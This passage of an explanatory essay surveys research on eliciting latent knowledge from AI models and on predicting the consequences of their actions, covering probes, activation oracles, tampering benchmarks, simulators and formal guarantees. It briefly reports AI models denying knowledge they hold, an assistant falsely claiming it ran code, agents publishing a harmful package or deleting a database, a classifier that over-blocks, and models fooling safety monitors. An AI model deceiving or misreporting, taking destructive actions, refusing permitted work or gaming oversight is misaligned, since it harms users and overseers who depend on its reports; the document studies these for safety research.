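These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could fit the training data, but not that training would be likely to produce one. Christiano and colleagues chose the stricter standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little time to replace it. Finding out what happens with existing models requires experiments.

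### Translating between two descriptions of the world

A direct translator needs to know which parts of the predictor's state correspond to the things people ask about. Christiano and colleagues work this out for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which ones depend on which. A person's own network might contain the variable "where the diamond is", with the values "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have no such variable. Instead it might have one for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The translation is then

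d = "in the vault" if, for some point (x, y, z) inside the vault, the value at (x, y, z) is "diamond".

This is easy because both networks contain diamonds. If the predictor only tracked atoms, we would need a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. An ontology is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world, and ontology identification is the problem of finding how the predictor's ontology corresponds to ours.

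Christiano and colleagues worried most about ontologies that are completely different from ours, with no parts a person would recognise as concepts, rather than ones that are just finer or coarser. They compared the task to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole universe. We might run it, see ourselves walking about and eventually find which numbers stand for people. The right correspondence might then be obvious, but they couldn't describe a procedure for recognising it that would work on any network. They also didn't know how much of the ELK problem this was, and suggested it could be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

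### What the predictor may not know

A reporter can only pass on what the predictor has worked out. Christiano and colleagues say the reporter has failed only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows better. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when the model correctly predicts an event's visible effects while the reporter denies the event. This is a reasonable test, but predicting the video well doesn't always require knowing where the diamond is.

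The predictor's training rewards it only for predicting the video. By the rules of probability,

P(v | y) = Σ_d P(d | y) P(v | y, d).

Once a photograph covers the lens, the video looks the same wherever the diamond is. P(v | y, d) is then some number c that doesn't depend on d, and since the probabilities P(d | y) add up to 1,

P(v | y) = c × Σ_d P(d | y) = c.

The predictor predicts the video correctly whether it represents the diamond as gone, wrongly represents it as safe, or doesn't represent its status at all. Its training would not correct a wrong or missing representation. If the diamond's status isn't represented, even the best direct translator can't report it.

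In this case the owner would do better to ask about the camera. The photograph does affect the video, so the predictor is more likely to represent it, and evidence of a photograph is enough to reject the plan. But the predictor might still not represent the photograph. If the picture in the training data has always stayed still after the vault runs a certain motor, the predictor could learn this regularity without representing anything about its cause. Christiano and colleagues accept that real predictors may use simple correlations like this.

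Such shortcuts work best for familiar actions. A predictor that is also accurate about new combinations of actions probably has to keep track of more of what is happening. Some hidden facts also become visible later. If the photograph may fall down after an hour, the predictor needs to know what is behind it to predict the rest of the video. The premise that the predictor knows the hidden facts is therefore strongest for a predictor that is accurate about unfamiliar plans, and for facts that eventually affect what it has to predict.

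The predictor may also be wrong. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it had concluded it was in a staged environment while it was publishing a harmful package on the real internet. It had no hidden knowledge for a reporter to reveal, and an honest answer about what the package would do would have been falsely reassuring. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans involve tampering, and the predictor foresees it in 90% of those. With a perfect reporter, people would reject 45 of them, and the other five would still look fine.

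### Models with a known error

Researchers need a model whose errors they understand to test whether its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) still contain the truth when its output is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 "quirky" models built for this purpose, made by training eight models separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" but makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, a model trained on the addition set accepts a sum in a "Bob" prompt only if the first digit is one too high, so it marks 37 + 25 = 72 as true and 37 + 25 = 62 as false.

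The researchers then trained probes, simple formulas that compute a score for "true" from a weighted sum of the activations. They trained these only on Alice's questions, where a probe could do equally well by finding the right answer or by finding what the model is about to output. These two rules give different results under "Bob". The choice between them is a small version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, except that the bad probe would copy the model's output rather than a person's belief.

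The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random false one. A guess scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. On average the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so its score was about

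0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.79.

Results varied widely around the averages. In the same hard test, this probe recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication but only 40% for science questions. Probes also worked better in the middle layers of the networks than near the end, where results were harder to predict.

These results are encouraging about whether the truth survives inside a model that outputs something else. But the hidden fact was the answer to an ordinary question, and nobody carried out a plan. The training also changed the weights only slightly in most of the models. A model trained throughout to mislead people might store the truth differently, or not at all.

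Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that learned what activations normally look like under "Alice" and flagged unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But in follow-up work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston (2025) tested many detectors and found that some did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

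### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), another early project, tested the SmartVault question much more directly. It used short Python programs in which the vault is a list and the diamond is an item in it. A "protector" and a "robber" take turns running a few lines of code. The program then prints three measurements: how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the description of the vault includes the word "Diamond".

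In one program, the robber removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock in its place. The protector has replaced the vault's shine measurement with a function that always returns the diamond's value, and its description with fixed text that mentions a diamond. All three measurements look right even though the diamond is gone.

A model first learns to predict what each program will print. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector of real diamonds without telling it which of the difficult programs involve tampering. They provide 5,000 easy programs in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 difficult ones in which they may be wrong. All three measurements look right in 10,000 of the difficult programs, but the diamond is missing in 2,000 of those, so anyone who trusted the measurements would be wrong one time in five. A model can learn the task easily if it gets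 the true labels, so the difficulty is learning it without them.

Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but left considerable room for improvement. The hidden fact was a consequence of an action, because whether the diamond is still in the list depends on what the code did. But the program's text contains everything that determines the answer, whereas the owner of the SmartVault also needs facts about the building. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves, using 76 templates for the harder actions, and no system was searching for a way to fool the measurements.

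The second dataset involves more of the outside world, but its labels are less grounded in fact. It contains stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target and may forge its bank's website instead. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what an auditor would find, and decided whether the money was really there. A detector that did well on this dataset would be good at recovering GPT-4's judgments about a piece of fiction, but nobody could check whether the plan would have worked.

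### Getting models to give up secrets

Since 2025, much of the experimental work has used facts that researchers planted in a model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a game like Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without using it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

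*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by training models to use a fact but deny knowing it. For example, one model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The technique that worked best in every setting was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which revealed the secret without access to the model's internals.

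Other researchers train a second model to read the activations of the first. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes such models, which answer questions about the activations in ordinary language. Its tests include a secret word and a model that further training had made misaligned, neither of which appeared in the oracles' training. An oracle is roughly what Christiano and colleagues meant by a reporter. In these tests, though, the researchers asked only about the model itself, and they knew the answers because they had put them there. They did not ask an oracle what would happen if someone carried out a plan.

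*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too general to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines cases in which a concept may be present in the activations without appearing in the oracle's answer. So if an oracle doesn't mention tampering, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't foreseen any.

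### A description that another model can use

Oracles need examples with known answers to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, proposed a method that doesn't. One model turns a set of activations, a, into a short English description. Another reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations, giving â. Training rewards the pair for making the difference

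‖a − â‖²

small. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, training was unstable from a standing start, so both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each set of activations.

The descriptions can contain information that the original model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed attributes like the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Nobody had planted these facts, so this is a more natural test than one that uses a secret word. But the writer's native language was already a fact about the text, not a result of anything the model did.

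Many entrants for the ELK prize also proposed rewarding a description for being useful to another model, and the weakness of that idea has shown up in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that started the pair of models on deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, the pair reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normal pair, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Even in the normal pair, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The experiment used a small model, and an implausible statement might still be accurate about what the model computes, so the results don't prove that the method fails. But they show that two models can communicate well in English sentences that would mislead a person who took them literally.

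### Questions whose answers people can check

A reporter can also be a second persona of the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate persona inside a model to reveal what the ordinary one leaves out. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" that shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant. In one example, the assistant falsely claims to have run some code and repeats the claim when the user asks about it. The observer correctly answers that the code never ran.

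The researchers trained the observer to answer questions such as how the assistant would respond to a given prompt, checking its answers against what the assistant did over several runs. On five tests of sycophancy, lying, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour, the observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907. An external model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, an activation oracle 0.796 and the assistant itself 0.776 when asked directly. Two larger models from other developers learned from the same data but scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps. One of the tests had only 40 examples, so small differences on it mean little.

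These are good results for a practical problem, but they mostly concern what the system will output, or what it did in producing an output. The researchers could supply correct answers because running a model is easy and harmless. They couldn't have trained the observer this way to predict what a deletion would destroy or how a patient would respond to a diet, because someone would have had to carry out each plan or find out its result by other means. The observer may also have no information about these things, since it has no more facts about the world than the assistant does.

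### The theory programme

The Alignment Research Center has continued to look for a solution that would work in the worst case. In the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano suggested that developers might avoid having to translate the predictor's concepts by asking instead whether it predicts a picture of the diamond for the normal reason. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but now because someone designed the copy to look like the original. A detector could raise an alarm at this change in the reason without having a definition of theft.

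This does address the consequences of actions, but it needs an exact account of what counts as the reason for a model's prediction, and Christiano didn't have one. He also proposed some toy tests. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid that has two cameras and a pressure plate, and a robber wakes up after 200 steps. A detector would have to distinguish plans that keep the diamond in place from plans that put a rock of the right colour in front of each camera. He expected a simple trained detector to pass, so the goal was to pass with a method that might also work on harder cases.

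The idea is now mostly on hold. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. He still thinks that if it worked, it would solve the problems of both deceptive systems and reward hacking.

Since 2025 the organisation has concentrated on estimating how often a model would do something terrible without waiting for it to happen in a test. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* imagines a detector, C, that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The aim is to estimate the average of C(f(x)) over the inputs x that the model f will receive. Suppose that C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the networks shows them to be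 independent. Then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this out by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

If this worked for real models, it would answer a question about outputs that testing can't. But the answer would only be as good as C, and the post acknowledges that a smarter model could find ways to fool C into passing a catastrophic output. The evaluator in the SmartVault faces the same problem, which the post mostly leaves aside. C also judges the output without the facts about the world that help determine what the output would do.

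Progress so far is mostly on much simpler networks. A contest that the Alignment Research Center launched to improve its estimates uses networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Christiano has nevertheless returned to run the organisation, and he explains the plan's chances in *Returning to ARC*. The plan depends on two claims. He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely. He thinks the second, that finding the explanation for a neural network isn't much harder than training the network, is less than 50% likely. He gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete, but thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

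Even a complete explanation of a model would leave some things out. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. No analysis of the weights can determine this, so someone has to measure it.

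## Finding out by trial, simulation or a model of the world

You can copy a folder to a spare machine, run `rm *` there and see what it deletes, without understanding the command or asking the AI model that wrote it. For outputs that are harder to try out, people can simulate the world in software, or write down a model of it and calculate what would follow.

### A trial in a laboratory

A randomised trial can measure an effect that nobody knows how to predict. Researchers randomly assign some people to use an AI system and others to do without it. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in whether they have the system, so a large enough difference in their results can be attributed to it.

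Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this method to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that has both good and dangerous uses. Leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and governments and AI companies worried about what untrained people might do with the models' help. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

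The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27.0% and 12.0%. The experts and forecasters overestimated both groups, so they underestimated how hard the tasks were, but they also expected the models to more than double the success rate.

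Knowing what the models could write was not enough to predict what novices would achieve with it. In the notation used for `rm *`, s included the participants' manual skill, their ability to notice a wrong answer, and the equipment. On one task the models often gave incorrect details, which an expert might have caught. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone.

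The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further before they failed.

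The models dated from mid-2025 and had their safety classifiers switched off, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and doing so would have made the work harder. A new trial could measure the effect of current models, but its results might also be out of date by the time they were published, since the results of this trial came out six months after the last session.

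### Sandboxes and staged release

For software, a trial can be much quicker. It can run in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from anything that matters. The spare machine with the copied folder can serve as a sandbox, but only if it is sealed. Anthropic and Irregular wrongly assumed that their sandbox was sealed.

Developers can also release a system to a few users first and then to more. Suppose that a fault harms one user in 2,000. If a million people receive the system at once, about 500 come to harm. If 1,000 people receive it first, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is harmed. If nobody is, and the next group has 10,000 people, the chance that the fault shows up there is

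1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%,

at a cost of about five people harmed. This assumes that the harm appears before the next stage, that somebody connects it with the system, and that the developer can then withdraw it.

If a harm takes a year to appear and the stages of a release are a week apart, everyone will have the system before anyone sees the harm. A staged release of any reasonable length would have missed the damage that the gases in old refrigerators did to the ozone layer.

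Other effects appear only when many people use a system. For example, a navigation system might find a short cut through a side street. If 1% of drivers used the system, they would save five minutes each, but if everyone used it, the side street would jam and they would all arrive late. A trial on 1% of drivers would not reveal this, because the harm comes from the number of drivers taking the same route.

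A small trial of an irreversible act limits the damage only if the damage stays inside the trial. Someone can test a new fertiliser on one field and lose at most that field's harvest. But a fungus, or a harmful software package that other programs install automatically, may spread beyond the test, in which case running the trial amounts to carrying out the act itself.

Even a harmless trial can mislead if it differs from real use. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that people spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

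Their other example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. They suggest that its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. Confirming this with 95% confidence would require about three million miles without a failure, by the arithmetic used for software tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the inference holds only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

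*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists four ways a test can differ from real use: what an agent observes, which actions it has, what its actions lead to, and what earns it a reward. In studies of agents that serve users in several languages, a model understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the tool's fields in the user's language, so the software couldn't execute the result. Testing only in English would have missed this failure.

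### Language models as simulators

Building a realistic test environment takes a lot of work, so some researchers have a language model imitate one. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced an early example, ToolEmu, in 2023. While an agent worked on a task, one language model made up the replies from its tools, such as a bank account or an email program, and another checked for dangerous mistakes. Human reviewers judged just over two thirds of the flagged failures realistic. ToolEmu is therefore useful for finding problems to investigate, including problems with tools that nobody has built, but finding no failures with it is only weak evidence that an agent is safe.

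Developers can also train agents in simulated environments. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes doing this without access to the real test environment. An agent trained this way may learn things that are true only in the simulation.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such simulations are. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. They gave seven recent language models each tool call, the tool's code and all the stored data, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. They then compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

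The models predicted the stored data correctly in 97–100% of cases when an action changed nothing, but in only 10–23% when it changed something. With five changes at once, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

An agent in the simulation often could not see the mistakes. For four of the seven models, 50–64% of the wrong predictions for actions with three or more changes still included exactly the right reply. For example, an order to sell shares might get the correct reply "Order completed" while the simulated account still holds the shares.

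One wrong value made the whole prediction count as wrong, and some values, such as the time at which the code ran, weren't in the input. In the main results, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so those results may understate what the same models can do. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model for the task, and it got 45.3% of all the cases right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven models.

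A language model is most useful as a simulator when there is no code to run, for example when the agent is writing to a customer, but in those cases there is no exact answer to check the simulation against.

### Looking ahead before acting

An agent can also use a simulation while it works. *R-WoM* (2025) describes a method in which the agent proposes several actions, a model simulates a few steps after each one, and the agent takes the action whose simulation scores highest.

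Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they look. If each simulated step has an independent 95% chance of being right, a chain of four steps is right 81% of the time, and a chain of twenty only 36%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that searching for the best action favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The top-rated plan therefore tends to disappoint again, this time because the simulation overrated it.

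*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to predict delayed harm without simulating every step. Before a computer-using agent acts, a language model predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task later. It then compares both predictions with a list of safety rules. If the action would break a rule, the agent receives an explanation and must propose another action.

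An agent's action can look harmless when it is taken but cause problems later. In one example, an agent has to get a programming project running, so it changes the computer's own version of Python. The project now works, but other parts of the system need the old version, and someone may have to reinstall the whole system to repair it. In another example, an agent deletes log files that an auditor will later need.

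Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model. SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a set of 100 tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. The agent also completed more tasks with SafePred, 35% instead of 22% on OS-Harm and 97.6% instead of 63.1% on WASP.

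The evidence about delayed harm is thinner. Judging from the percentages, 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved it. The agent kept to the rules in 41 of them without any guard, and in all 44 with SafePred. It also kept to the rules in all 44 with a general safety warning in the prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but this seems to be the figure for all 100 tasks. Judging from the paper's other numbers, it completed 11 of the 44, one more than with no guard. A language model judged whether the agent had kept to the rules, and nobody waited to see whether the predicted harms would have happened.

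A prediction can also be correct but leave out what matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update. A model correctly predicts that the installation will succeed, but the prediction omits the fact that the update comes from an unverified source. People judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten models plausible, but plausibility isn't enough to decide whether an agent should go ahead.

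Hu and colleagues therefore also tested whether models chose correctly between carrying out an action, asking the user and blocking it. One small model let through only 0.08% of the actions it should have stopped, but it never asked the user when it should have, and it blocked 99.9% of the actions that the rules prohibited. Someone who looked only at the 0.08% could mistake a strong habit of refusing for an understanding of consequences. Further training could make models better at including the relevant evidence while making their decisions worse.

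### World model, safety specification and verifier

These systems' predictions come with no guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI systems should have one, as should aircraft and nuclear power plants. They compare the current state of AI safety with the early history of bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers with a better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

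Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A proof about a program usually concerns its inputs and outputs. The world model is used to extend the proof to outcomes. In the notation used for `rm *`, the model supplies P(o | y, s), and the specification marks some values of o as unacceptable.

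A warehouse robot shows how the parts fit together. The specification is that the robot must never hit a person while it is moving. The world model contains four numbers. The robot travels at v = 1 metre per second, takes τ = 0.1 seconds to react and slows by at least a = 2 metres per second every second. People may move in any direction at up to w = 2 metres per second. The robot needs τ + v/a = 0.6 seconds to stop. In that time it travels vτ + v²/(2a) = 0.35 metres, and a person can come 1.2 metres closer. The robot therefore meets the specification if it brakes whenever a person comes within

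0.35 + 1.2 = 1.55 metres.

The model allows every movement people could make up to a certain speed, rather than predicting where anyone will walk, and the proof covers all of these movements. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general this way, because a model that predicted people accurately would have to be about as intelligent as a person.

Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and some parts of self-driving cars. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the world model as a program that experts then inspect. They rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, such as most of the language models in the experiments above, ranks just above having no model at all. The most ambitious models would come with a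 proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof behind the robot's guarantee is valid but assumes a dry floor, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone spills oil in the warehouse. If the robot can then slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2.8 metres to stop instead of 1.55.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes this objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that reality is complicated and partly unknown, so anyone who relies on a proof about a world model still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

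He gives the example of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each product is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

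Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a neural network with a few billion weights is far too large for existing verification tools. He adds that if developers used AI only to write verified software, they would still lack a safe substitute for general AI systems, because machine learning does some things better than any program people can write explicitly. He still wants verification to be one of several approaches.

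Defenders mainly reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. The warehouse's owner could assume that the floor is always slippery and that people may run at 5 metres per second. The robot would then have to start braking when a person is 6.1 metres away, which covers the oil even if nobody predicted it. But in a busy warehouse the robot might hardly ever move, and the proof still wouldn't cover a worker who falls from a ladder at more than 5 metres per second.

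The guarantee can also include the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model over n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, that is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Knowing ε is the hard part. Engineers can estimate it for brakes by testing them thousands of times, but nobody has a comparable record of a new economic policy's effects.

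Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, although people can only write down the assumptions they know they are making. If Anthropic and Irregular had needed a written model of their test environment, it would have included the assumption that the environment had no route to the internet, and somebody might have tested that.

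Their least convincing reply is that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out complicated harmful plans. But a model inside the system isn't necessarily one that people can inspect. Harm also doesn't always require an accurate model. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently did so because its model of the situation was wrong.

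The objection and the main reply apply to different cases. A cautious model can work well in a narrow setting where engineers know most of what can go wrong and can limit the rest, for example by keeping ladders out of the robot's aisles. For an agent that sends emails, writes software and gives advice, any model cautious enough to be safe may prevent the agent from doing anything useful.

### A limit on harm when nobody knows which theory is right

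An evaluator who doesn't trust any single world model can use several. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right. If the committee instead acts on the highest of its members' estimates of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

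Some theories are more plausible than others, so the committee shouldn't let a very unlikely one block everything. Take the plan to spread a fungus over wheat fields, and let harm mean that it destroys the neighbours' barley:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fungus dies in winter | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| It survives but stays in the field | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
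| It spreads slowly | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| It spreads quickly | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.062, so the average chance of harm is 6.2%. If the farmers accept risks of up to 10%, they would approve the plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the theory with the largest product instead. Here that theory is "spreads slowly", which gives a 40% chance of harm, so the farmers would reject the plan. They prove that with enough independent observations of the same kind, the chance of harm under this cautious theory is at least as high as the true chance.

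An agent's observations aren't independent, because they depend on what it has already done. For this case the paper has another rule. List the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose probability is at least a share α of the total for it and all those above it. The estimate of harm is the highest among the theories that remain. If

α < δ × (the probability that the true theory had before any data),

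then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate.

Suppose each theory about the fungus started with a probability of 0.25. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.0125. At α = 0.01, all four theories remain and the estimate is 90%. Raising α to 0.05 removes "spreads quickly", whose share is 0.02. This lowers the estimate to 40%, but it also lowers the confidence to just under 80%.

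The rule becomes extremely cautious as the number of theories grows. If a million theories start out equally probable, 95% confidence requires α to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out then stays on the list, and a single theory that predicts harm is enough to block an action.

A small experiment in the paper shows the same conflict. An agent plays a slot machine with ten levers and doesn't know how well each one pays. If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends. With a very small α, the rule rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging over the theories.

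The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, which is Hatfield-Dodds's objection in mathematical form. If nobody on a committee knows that grapefruit interacts with simvastatin, the committee could unanimously approve grapefruit for a patient taking the drug, whatever value of α it used.

The rule offers an attractive answer to the SmartVault problem, where the owner may see only a picture of the diamond. One theory might predict whether harm happens, and another whether the instruments record it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the instruments work, so the data alone can't show which is right. But with a small enough α, both stay on the list until the instruments first fail. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the evaluator can reject a plan to tamper without knowing which theory is right. Someone still has to include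 that theory on the list and work out what it predicts for each plan.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and others have since proposed building an AI system around this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own. It could screen the actions of other AI systems by estimating the risk of each proposed action and blocking or replacing any that exceeded a threshold. During an agent's training, it could also suggest changes and generate difficult test cases.

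SafePred already screens actions in a similar way, but without a limit on its errors. The proposed filter is meant to have one, but according to the proposal, more research must show whether such a filter could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides what it is doing. The published theory is still far from a working filter. The slot machine's ten features each have two possible values, which allows only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every one. No computer could do that for all plausible theories about the effects of an email or a new drug.

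Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities instead, and list its errors among the problems they haven't solved. An agent that learned which actions the network rates as less harmful than they are could choose those actions. To correct for this, the designers would need to know how large the network's errors can be on the actions an agent is most likely to pick, which are not the ones the network was trained on.
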